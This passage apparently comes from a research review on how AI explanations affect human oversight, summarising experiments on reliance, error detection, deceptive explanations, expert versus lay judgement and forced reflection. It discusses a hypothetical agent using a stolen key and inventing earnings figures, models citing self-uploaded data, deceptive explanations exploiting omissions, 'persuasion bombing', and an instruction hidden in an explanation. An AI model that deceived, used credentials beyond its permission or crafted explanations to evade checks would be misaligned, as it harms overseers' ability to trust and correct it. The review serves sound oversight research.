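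The researchers wanted questions that people could not answer from memory, so they kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. They asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. The sources came from a search engine built on a language model. All were real and relevant, and most of their information was accurate.

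Treating disagreement with Theta as rejection gives the following hit and false-alarm rates. The d′ and c values are rough because they come from percentages pooled across participants.

| What people saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Answer and reasons | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Answer and sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
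| Answer, reasons and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

The negative d′ values mean that people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. They did so because the wrong answers to the chosen questions tended to look more plausible.

Written reasons made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Agreement rose by 11 percentage points for right answers and by about 5 for wrong ones, and Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. In signal detection terms, the reasons mostly changed the criterion, meaning how readily people accepted an answer. Reasons also raised people's average confidence after a wrong answer from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer fell from 65% to 28%, though a follow-up might have revealed the mistake.

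Sources, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Adding reasons to the sources undid much of the benefit for detection, reducing the share of wrong answers that people rejected from 31.8% to 23.1%.

A firm that looked only at accuracy could have sound statistical grounds for showing reasons and sources together, even though its customers would catch fewer errors than with sources alone. If the rates in the table held at other levels of reliability, people would get more questions right with both than with sources alone once Theta was right more than about 57% of the time. Most commercial systems would easily exceed that level on ordinary factual questions.

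Sources had these effects even though participants clicked on a link in only about a quarter of the cases that offered any, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When Theta was wrong, most people who opened a link still answered incorrectly, but they were right more often than people who had links and didn't open them (37% vs. 24%). Participants chose whether to click, so some of that gap may reflect differences between the people who did and those who didn't.

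Visible contradictions also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI claimed that over two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent (p = 0.002). But they accepted about 73% when there was no explanation, so the contradictions did little more than cancel the harm of giving an explanation. The contradictions also arose by chance in three questions, which may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

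Talking with the AI may not help users notice its errors either. In a smaller study that preceded the experiment, 16 people answered questions by talking with ChatGPT. They submitted its wrong answer in 9 of the 13 cases where its first reply was wrong. The researchers then suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong, and had people try the questions again. The final answer changed in only 3 of 47 cases. Sixteen people are too few for a firm estimate.

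### Neutral and persuasive reasons

The reasons in Kim and colleagues' experiment were fluent and one-sided. If persuasive writing caused the harm, plainer explanations should do less of it. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 online participants in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Using short profiles, some participants judged whether a student would pass a course, and others judged whether a person earned more than a certain income. All saw a prediction by OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which was right on roughly 67% to 76% of the profiles. One group saw only the prediction, while the other three also saw reasons the model had written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

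Accuracy did not change measurably as the writing became more persuasive (p = 0.44), though the researchers had predicted it would fall. The match between people's confidence and their accuracy did not change measurably either. The researchers had also predicted that people would follow the AI more as persuasion increased. Reliance rose with explanations, but the only significant difference was between neutral reasons and no reasons (p = 0.03). The increase was marginal for mildly persuasive reasons. The extreme version seems to have been too strong for some readers, and people took longer to decide after reading it.

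So removing the salesmanship may not remove the problem, since the plainest reasons produced the clearest increase in reliance.

Relying more on an AI that is usually right should raise accuracy. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people follow it more often on right and wrong predictions alike, each additional percentage point of reliance should add 0.4 points of accuracy. Accuracy would stay level only if half of the extra agreement fell on wrong predictions, which make up just 30% of the total. Marusich and colleagues found signs of this when they separated the results by whether the AI was right. People who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

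They did not plan that analysis in advance, and the study may have missed a real improvement in accuracy. A five-point rise in reliance would be expected to improve accuracy by only two points, which is hard to detect with 40 people in each group. The result does agree with Kim and colleagues, who used a different task and a more accurate AI and found that giving reasons made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

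### Flaws in the reasoning itself

People might do better if they looked for faults in the reasoning instead of asking whether the conclusion sounds right. Park, Deng and colleagues tested whether lay readers can find such faults in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025). Each of 800 online workers saw one picture with a short description of a moral situation, a model's chain of thought about it, and a verdict that the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. Some chains were sound. The researchers had edited each of the others to contain one of three flaws: an omission of a necessary step, a contradiction between two steps, or a hallucination, meaning a detail found in neither the picture nor the text. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

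| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Approximate d′ | Readers who missed the error but still agreed or trusted strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | – |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.7 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 14.5% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.4 | 13.0% |

These detection rates are higher than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and they show that lay readers can find some faults in a chain of thought. The question participants had to answer probably helped, because it suggested that there might be an error. A customer who reads the paragraph under an earnings table gets no such prompt. The experiment also had no group that saw the verdict without reasoning, so we can't tell whether people judge the verdict better with a chain of thought than without one.

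Readers who noticed a flaw in the reasoning gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99 on a seven-point scale. Those who missed the flaw gave it 3.12, close to the 3.23 it received when the reasoning was sound.

Readers' weakness at spotting omissions is the most worrying result for oversight. A contradiction or an invented detail appears in the text, but a reader can notice a missing step only by knowing what should have been there. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing steps too obvious to state, which would make the omissions less serious than they look. But the earnings agent's use of a stolen key is not an obvious step. Its paragraph on method could leave out the key and still be accurate in every sentence, and the customer could not tell from the text that a login was missing.

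Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. Readers reported errors in 50% of cases when the wording was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), 47% when it was neutral and 41% when it was confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"). The researchers conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, readers flagged 58% of the flawed chains, which is higher than all three averages, so the averages apparently include sound chains too. A confident tone seems to make people report fewer errors, but some of the drop could be in false alarms, so these averages don't establish that it makes people worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

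Length may also matter. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 professionals from fields such as finance and healthcare judge whether a language model had answered 15 critical-thinking questions correctly. In the seven wrong responses, the researchers changed only the conclusion, so that it no longer followed from the reasoning. They divided the responses, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length.

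Participants caught an estimated 54% of the wrong responses of medium length, but only 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones. They also accepted 81% of correct medium-length responses, compared with 72% of short ones and 80% of long ones, so the advantage of medium length doesn't come simply from a greater readiness to reject.

These results are too uncertain to justify setting a word limit. The 95% confidence intervals run from 36% to 71% for medium responses and from 13% to 42% for short ones. The seven wrong responses were spread over three lengths, so each estimate depends on two or three questions, and one unusually easy question could produce the peak. The true uncertainty is probably even larger, because each person judged all 15 questions but the statistical model allowed only for differences between questions, not between people.

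Participants accepted many conclusions that contradicted the reasoning directly above them. Some did notice, and one said the reasoning was fine until "a switch at the end". Friedman and colleagues suggest separating the reasoning from the conclusion on the screen to make a mismatch easier to see, but they did not test this design.

### Differences among lay users

Lay users differ widely in their experience of AI. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 online participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They recorded a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final decision, so researchers could count how often they changed their minds after seeing the suggestion. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. Depending on the group, participants saw the suggestion alone or with an explanation of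 which facts about the student had counted most, shown as highlights, a bar chart or text.

Cases where the AI contradicted the person's first choice are the most revealing. The table shows how often people in these cases switched to the AI's answer after reading a text explanation.

| Readers of text explanations | Switched when the AI was wrong | Switched when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No prior experience with AI | 73.3% | 76.7% |
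| Prior experience with AI | 36.9% | 51.1% |

People without AI experience followed the text almost regardless of whether it was right. Experienced people changed their choices less often, so they kept more of their correct choices and also more of their mistakes. They showed some ability to tell right from wrong text, following it 14 points more often when it was right, compared with 3 points for inexperienced people.

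Experience did not protect people with every type of explanation, though. With bar charts, the experienced group switched in 59% of the cases where the AI was wrong and in 53% of those where it was right. The chart and the text presented the same kind of information about which facts had counted, so it's hard to see why only the chart would mislead experienced people, and the difference may well be due to chance. Spillner and colleagues examined these splits only descriptively, after the original study had gone wrong, and each person saw just four wrong suggestions. The text and bar-chart groups also took part in a later round with a different AI model, so differences between them and the group that had no explanation may not be due to the format alone.

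The researchers had hidden an instruction in one of the explanations, telling readers to choose the option that the data did not support. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. Their final decisions were about as accurate as those of people in an earlier laboratory test, so they weren't simply clicking through the study. In the case with the hidden instruction, the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and people seem to have seen no reason to read further. Across the study, they spent about half as long on the final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

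This is a sensible way to save effort, but a warning inside an explanation may then reach only the readers who already doubt the answer. If invented earnings figures are close to what the customer expected, the customer may not read the paragraph on method, however candid it is. Asking people to commit to a first choice, as this study did, may itself change how they use advice.

### From honest errors to deception

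Most of the wrong advice in these experiments stands in for ordinary mistakes, but *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) studied explanations that mislead. Its 1,192 participants, all in the United States, rated how true 20 statements were on a scale from 1 to 5. Some rated news headlines and others trivia. After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI and could revise their answer. One group saw only a label, "true" or "false", while the other also saw a reason for the label. About half of the feedback was deceptive, meaning that it called a false statement true or a true statement false.

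The researchers produced the reasons by having GPT-3, an early large language model, complete sentences such as "This is TRUE because...". They then selected fluent, relevant completions and checked their truth and logic. One deceptive explanation supported a false headline about an event at Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, with convincing details about a nationwide bus tour.

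Deceptive labels raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and deceptive explanations raised it by another 0.32 (p = 0.009). Deceptive explanations also lowered belief in true headlines more than deceptive labels did. This comparison matters most for oversight because both groups saw the same false verdict and only the reasons differed, so the reasons themselves misled people further.

The claim in the paper's title is less well supported. Danry and colleagues measured persuasiveness by how far ratings moved after the feedback, and ratings moved further after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. But someone who already rates a true headline as true has little room to move when an honest explanation confirms it, and a lot of room when a deceptive one contradicts it. Ratings could therefore move further after deceptive explanations even if both kinds were equally convincing.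 The researchers preregistered their main analysis but not this comparison.

Scores on a test of the tendency to stop and reflect did not predict how well participants resisted deceptive feedback on headlines. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation, though this self-reported measure may reflect overconfidence instead of knowledge. Participants believed false headlines less when the explanation was logically invalid, meaning that its stated reason would not support the verdict even if the reason were true. Their belief was 0.35 points lower than with a logically valid explanation (p = 0.02). For true headlines, the effect was not significant.

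That is consistent with what Kim et al. and Park et al. found about contradictions. Lay readers can at least sometimes use a fault visible in the text to notice that the AI is wrong. They do much worse when the argument is coherent but one of its premises is false or missing.

It is doubtful, however, that this experiment tests a different kind of AI. Danry and colleagues had a model argue for a verdict that they had assigned, and Kim and colleagues produced the reasons for Theta's wrong answers in much the same way. Participants in both experiments saw a fluent case for something false, whether it was called a "deceptive explanation" or an "incorrect response". The similar results offer some reassurance that findings about ordinary errors carry over to deliberate falsehoods of this simple kind. But because the explanations were so alike, the experiment on deception goes less far beyond the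 others than its title suggests.

A misaligned agent could differ from the AIs in these experiments. The participants judged claims about headlines, populations, students or moral situations, whereas the customer of the earnings agent would have to judge the agent's account of its own actions, usually with no independent record. People may be especially likely to trust such accounts. In Kim and colleagues' study with ChatGPT, 9 of the 16 participants thought its reasons described at least somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answer, although nothing they saw could establish that.

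About half the advice from Theta and from Danry and colleagues' AI was wrong, a much higher share than most real overseers see. Long runs of good work from an AI could make customers less watchful, but experiments with 8 or 20 judgements per person are too short to measure how much.

None of the explanations adapted to their readers, either. The researchers wrote or selected them beforehand, so the flaws were fixed. A model that learned in training which explanations people accept could come to avoid contradictions and rely on omissions, even if nobody intended it. Detection rates for honest errors would then overstate how often people would catch that model's flaws. This is an inference from which flaws people catch, and the size of the difference is unknown. In some settings the rates could instead be too low, if customers who know that a system may deceive them read its reports with more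 suspicion than these participants had reason to feel.

Sources were the most helpful addition in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but their value against a misaligned agent is uncertain for the same reason. The links in that experiment led to real pages that the fictitious model had no part in writing. If an agent cited data that it had uploaded itself, as some of the OpenAI models did, a customer who clicked on the link would find the agent's own figures, which would appear to confirm its claim.

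## Do domain experts judge explained AI advice better than lay users?

Lay users seem to catch an AI's errors mainly when the fault is visible in the explanation. Experts should be better at catching less visible faults, because a doctor can compare a stated symptom with the patient, and an engineer may know that a job requires a login the agent never mentioned. But someone who knows a subject well may know little about how a particular model fails, and may be too busy to check its work. Most experiments with experts test only whether knowing the subject helps, and the results are mixed.

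### Screening health projects

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, a platform that runs competitions for social ventures. In the first screening for the platform's 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, 72 experts and 156 members of the wider community decided which of 48 submissions deserved further review. They made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each, using a checklist of objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, and subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement.

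GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each submission and listed the criteria behind each recommendation to fail. Each screener was randomly assigned to two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation alone, and a recommendation with written reasons.

Screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission than those without it. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology firm Okoone, reports that in the latest version of the research, screeners agreed with the AI roughly 75% of the time in both AI conditions. Unaided screeners reached the same verdict as the AI 54% of the time.

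Lane and colleagues have changed their conclusion about decision quality. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reported that AI recommendations improved decisions with or without reasons, and that adding reasons brought no further improvement. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes the latest version, in which only recommendations without reasons improved quality. Neither version finds that reasons helped, but the latest one implies that adding them cancelled the benefit of the advice.

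"Quality" here means agreement with a panel of four experts, who could themselves misjudge early-stage ideas. By this measure, the reasons substantially increased false rejections, in which a screener failed a submission that the panel would have advanced. They also made screeners less likely to let weak submissions through.

Rejections in this experiment were of submissions, not of the AI's output. When the AI wrongly advised failing a good submission, a screener could correct the error only by passing it. Lane and colleagues call such a correction a productive override, and screeners made fewer of them when the AI gave reasons. Overall agreement with the AI was about the same with and without reasons, so the reasons seem to have mainly changed which recommendations people followed, making them readier to follow advice to reject. A manager who tracked only how often staff agreed with the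 AI would have seen almost no difference between the two conditions.

In the first version of the paper, the AI had similar effects on experts and community screeners. The comparison is useful because both groups judged the same submissions with the same advice. However, the researchers counted MIT Solve employees, sponsors and reviewers as experts. These people know the competition, but some may know little about global health. Also, the comparison only measures how much people followed the AI, and two groups can follow it equally often even if one is better at judging when to reject its advice.

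The type of criterion mattered more. When the AI advised failing a submission on subjective criteria, people followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. On objective criteria, reasons made no significant difference. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations are useful when they let people verify the AI's advice. A screener can check whether a submission is missing a fact, but can't confirm from the submission whether an idea is promising, so a fluent argument can sway the screener more.

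Lane and colleagues also tracked mouse clicks and found that people who clicked more while considering an objective fail recommendation were more likely to override it, especially when the recommendation came with reasons. The researchers suggest that good screeners have "AI interaction expertise", a skill at questioning AI advice that differs from subject knowledge. The distinction is sensible, but clicks are weak evidence for it because people who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked around to find support. The experiment also had no separate test of this skill.

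*Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) advises organisations to withhold AI rationales when screening ideas. That advice suits a competition, where rejecting a brilliant project may be worse than reading another weak one. According to Okoone, the researchers think rationales could be useful in fraud detection or compliance, where an organisation may want its staff to reject more readily. An engineer who supervises an agent may want the same, provided most of the extra rejections are of bad actions.

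### True statements in support of a wrong diagnosis

Researchers can score judgments against firmer answers in medical experiments than in a competition for new ideas. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to examine 80 chest X-rays each. They sought participants who were trained to read them but were not radiologists. For each image, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw 20 cases with only the suggestion, 20 with a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced the suggestion, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

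Written explanations alone led to significant overreliance. Adding a heatmap reduced it, and the combination was the most useful format overall. A heatmap shows the reader where to look, so it may have led doctors to check the text against the image, though the experiment didn't test that directly.

Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. These ratings don't measure whether the suggested finding was correct, because an explanation can contain an accurate description of a shadow on the lung and a wrong conclusion about it. They also don't measure whether the explanation was faithful to how the model reached its finding.

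When the AI was wrong, explanations containing a lot of incorrect information helped people catch the error. In one case, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a collapse of part of the lung, and participants did better with its poor explanations than with the suggestion alone. People were more likely to accept a wrong suggestion when its explanation was mostly correct. For example, highly rated explanations led participants to agree with a wrong suggestion of bleeding in the lungs. Poor explanations also did harm when the AI was right, because they made people less likely to follow its advice.

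So medical training lets people detect faults that a lay reader would miss, such as a description that doesn't match the X-ray. But participants used the quality of the explanation as a clue to the quality of the answer, which works only when better explanations accompany better answers. A developer who made the explanations more accurate without improving the diagnoses could leave doctors worse at catching the remaining errors. A deceptive model could exploit the same weakness by combining true observations with one bad inference. Kayser and colleagues tested only ordinary errors, so we don't know how well doctors would resist an explanation designed to mislead them.

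### Physicians and the public

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Each lay person looked at 12 photographs of marks on the skin and decided whether each mark was melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw its answer and its confidence. Some groups also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model.

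AI help raised lay accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8% on average. The table shows how accuracy changed with each format, in percentage points.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The formats that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, as would happen if they made people defer more to the AI. Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. They also gave the best overall accuracy, because the AI was usually right.

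The physicians had a much harder task. They saw photographs of many skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without help, they got the first diagnosis right only 11.5% of the time. AI help raised this by 21.5 points, to about 33%. Showing only the AI's answer brought the largest gain, 25.8 points, and adding written explanations the smallest, 17.7 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy barely changed with any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise acts as a "cognitive firewall" against misleading explanations.

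The numbers give two reasons for caution.

First, physicians had little accuracy to lose. They were right 11.5% of the time unaided, so their accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 points, whereas lay people started near 70%. Accuracy also doesn't reflect a common form of deference. If a physician replaces a wrong first diagnosis with the AI's wrong suggestion, the physician has followed bad advice but the score stays the same.

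Second, physicians also passed over a lot of good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of their cases, yet their own first diagnosis was right in only 33%. Even if all their correct first diagnoses came in cases where the AI was right, they put its correct answer first at most about 42% of the time. They often listed it second or third instead, since one of their three diagnoses was right in about 60% of cases. A reader who is slow to adopt any AI suggestion will adopt fewer wrong ones, but this reflects a stricter criterion, not necessarily greater sensitivity.

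Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks are not directly comparable, so they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The share of "deferential" participants, who got nothing right when the AI was wrong, was about 7 percentage points higher among students (p = 0.037).

This is the better test of expertise, but its measure does not separate deference from lack of skill. It counts people as deferential if they got none of the cases with wrong advice right, and each physician saw about 2.5 such cases. Someone who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of being counted as deferential. For someone right 8% of the time, the chance would be about 81%. A small gap in diagnostic skill could therefore produce the whole difference between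 students and physicians, even if both groups deferred equally.

The evidence on confidence is more encouraging. Physicians' confidence correlated much more strongly with their accuracy when they had written explanations (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08), and the benefit held when the AI was wrong. Among lay people, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong. A physician who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can order a test or ask a colleague, so an explanation may help an expert oversee an AI even if it doesn't improve the expert's first answer.

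The persuasive effect fades sharply with clinical training, "though not completely", according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI. When physicians saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis, the share who counted as deferential rose most with written explanations, by 19 points. Because physicians were randomly assigned, differences in skill are a less likely cause of this increase, but each group had only about 19 physicians, so it amounts to three or four people.

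*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* studied dermatologists, who, unlike primary care physicians, are skin specialists. They used an AI that explained its diagnoses with text and marked regions of the image. Their confidence and their trust in the system rose significantly compared with an AI that gave no explanation. These results show that the specialists liked the explanations, but not that they became better at rejecting wrong diagnoses.

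### Explanations that experts can alter

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested a type of model that first estimates whether human-defined features, or concepts, are present and then computes its answer from those estimates. For a skin image, the concepts include "plaque" and "scale". The user can read the estimates, change one with a slider and see whether the model's answer changes.

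Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology, including consultants and trainees, each judged ten images of melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the ten. The clinicians agreed with its original answer 77.5% of the time and were right 78.3% of the time. If each image had only two possible answers, these figures imply that the clinicians rejected about half of the model's wrong answers and about a tenth of its right ones.

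That is respectable detection, but we can't tell from the study how much the explanations contributed. Every clinician saw concept explanations, so no group saw the AI's answer alone or worked unaided. The twelve dermatology clinicians might have done as well without explanations.

The lay part of the study did include a group without explanations. The 104 lay participants, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with an AI that suggested moves. Concept explanations raised the share of best moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with a highly accurate model, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Agreement with the AI also rose in both cases, so greater deference may explain much of the gain, as with the hotel reviews.

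The study can't establish whether experts used the explanations better, because the clinicians diagnosed skin conditions while the other group played blackjack. Clinicians agreed with the model's original answer in 66% of the cases where they changed a concept and 82% of the cases where they didn't. Blackjack players agreed with it 77% of the time either way. Clinicians may have used the sliders when their training gave them reason to doubt the model, whereas players may have used them mostly out of curiosity. But the clinicians' figure comes from only 32 cases and seven people, and their doubts probably came before they touched the sliders.

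Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 changes altered the model's answer. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that the model weighed the concepts differently from the people using it. In this kind of model, the answer does depend on the listed concepts, so the explanation is more faithful than a paragraph of reasons written afterwards. But a dermatologist who knows what a plaque suggests about a patient still doesn't know how much it affects the model's answer. People had to experiment with the model to find out.

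### What developers look at

Experimenters show people an explanation and ask them for a decision, whereas experts at work choose what to read. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used software agents, 12 of them daily. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

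The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed actions the agent must never take, and agreed on a plan with it. They also divided large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. After the agent finished, they compared the old and new code, ran tests, and sometimes asked another language model to judge the result.

The developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and those who looked at reasoning or action logs usually skimmed them. One developer estimated that the agent's explanations of its actions were wrong about 10% of the time, and noted that it sounded confident anyway. Developers more often noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an agent taking unusually long.

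Skipping the agent's reasoning can be sensible. If a developer can run a small piece of code and see whether it works, reading several pages about how the agent wrote it may add little. The developers also checked more carefully when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype.

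Some of their shortcuts are riskier. Several developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful record of what it had done, but the agent writes the plan before doing the work, so the plan can't include anything it improvises later. Some developers treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

Developers with these habits could miss what the earnings agent did. Its plan might have listed searching for company filings and compiling the figures. Even an honest plan would not have mentioned other people's keys, because the agent turned to them only after running into difficulty. A test could confirm that the table had the right columns and a number in every cell. A comparison of old and new files would show the finished table but not the login. The evidence of misconduct was in the action log, which these developers seldom read closely.

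The interviews covered only a small group of heavy users in July and August 2025, and they couldn't measure how many errors the developers missed. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers could skip the logs partly because they gave agents small tasks. They warn that a quick scan could let subtle errors through on longer tasks.

### Three kinds of expertise

Subject knowledge protects overseers when an explanation makes a claim they can check against the case. The doctors in Kayser and colleagues' experiment could use a false description of an X-ray to reject the diagnosis. Their knowledge helped much less when the description was true and only the diagnosis was wrong. Expertise also seems to help little when there is no agreed answer, as with the subjective criteria at MIT Solve.

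Knowing how a model fails is a separate skill from domain expertise. One of the developers had gradually learned what an agent gets wrong and what it almost always gets right, which helped in deciding how closely to guide it. A dermatologist using a new diagnostic model has no such experience with it. This knowledge can also become outdated, because a new version of the model may fail in different ways. None of these studies compared experts who were given a list of the model's known weaknesses with experts who weren't, which would be a simple way to measure how much this knowledge helps.

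Time is the hardest of the three to assess. Lane and colleagues describe screening as high-volume work in which people use the coherence of an explanation as a shortcut. All their screeners faced that workload, so the experiment can't show whether experts with an hour per submission would have outperformed the community screeners. Extra time helps only if people spend it on independent evidence. MIT Sloan describes "persuasion bombing", in which a language model responds to a person's attempts to check its work with increasingly forceful arguments until the person gives in. An expert who spends an extra half hour questioning the model could end up more convinced without being better informed.

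For ordinary errors, expertise seems to give some protection, though less than the contrast between physicians and the public suggests. For misalignment, an organisation may look for the wrong kind of expertise. A financial analyst might recognise the invented earnings figures as implausible without suspecting that the agent had used a stolen key, while a security engineer might spot the key but accept the figures. Professional auditors study the model itself rather than judging its advice.

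## Do criticism, opposing arguments and forced reflection catch more errors?

Almost every explanation so far has supported the answer it came with, so readers had to think of any objections themselves. Some designers try to make overseers think of objections before they approve anything, while others have an AI supply them. Either approach could help overseers catch more errors, or it could just make them reject more answers, whether correct or not.

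### Thinking before accepting

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think for themselves before they can continue. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgements.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied forced reflection to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their designs included delaying the AI's suggestion and showing it only to people who asked for it. Another common design has people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so they can compare the two. They found that forced reflection reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, so a firm that chooses its interface by customer ratings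 could discard the version that helps people catch the most errors.

Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three designs meant to force reflection failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. In an experiment by Spillner and colleagues, everyone committed to an answer first, but people without AI experience still switched to most of the wrong AI answers that came with a text explanation.

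Ghosh and colleagues tested forced reflection on plans, the lists of steps that many AI agents now show before or alongside their work. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind each step, a second considered how the result would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

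People who examined assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than people who answered "what if" questions (p = 0.008). People who got no questions fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group. The experiment therefore suggests that examining assumptions works better than answering "what if" questions, but not that either works better than getting no questions. Participants, however, thought the "what if" questions were more helpful.

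A second analysis in the paper adjusts for differences between people and tasks. As printed, it gives the assumptions group the lowest accuracy, although the plain averages give that group the highest. The ranking of the tasks is also reversed, so a coding error seems more likely than a real contradiction, but Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent.

### Writing a reason for each decision

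The evidence for written justification is stronger. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) ran an experiment in a data science course at an American university. Students wrote a short research proposal, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then suggested eight changes to it, four sound and four flawed, as the researchers had instructed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended an irrelevant data source. The others misinterpreted possible results or proposed a structure unsuitable for the document.

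A random half of the 129 students in the main comparison accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the other half also had to write a brief reason for each decision. As before, the d′ and c values are rough.

| What students had to do | Flawed suggestions rejected | Sound suggestions rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 35% | 19% | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Accept or reject, with a reason | 59% | 14% | 1.31 | 0.43 |

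Students who wrote reasons caught far more flawed suggestions without rejecting more of the sound ones, so the gain seems to be a real improvement in detection.

Requiring a separate decision on each suggestion didn't have this effect without the written reasons. Of the students who only had to decide on each suggestion, 31% accepted all eight, compared with 16% of those who also wrote reasons. In a third group, students could accept everything at once, and 32% did.

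Excluding students who accepted everything, the median time was about five minutes when students were asked for reasons and two minutes when they were not. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time may account for some of the benefit, and that asking for reasons may hint that something is wrong. An engineer with an hour to review a long log could give reasons for only a few decisions.

Many of the reasons were also shallow, such as "it's reasonable" or "worth adding". The invented theory is the flaw most like the earnings agent's invented figures, and students often rejected it for the wrong reason. Twenty-four objected that the theory was irrelevant to their argument or contradicted it, and 18 of them raised no other objection. Only 14 students questioned whether the theory was true. The 18 might have accepted an invented theory that supported their argument.

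Some of the students who spotted the invention already knew the research on learning, so written justification may help most when people have relevant knowledge but wouldn't otherwise stop to use it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes a more demanding record that also states what would have changed the decision, so that a third party can test it. The paper supports this proposal only with illustrations.

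### Learning where the model fails

Overseers could also learn in advance what kinds of mistakes a model makes. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide which patterns are worth teaching:

coverage = the model's errors that fit the pattern / all the model's errors

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern / right answers that fit the pattern

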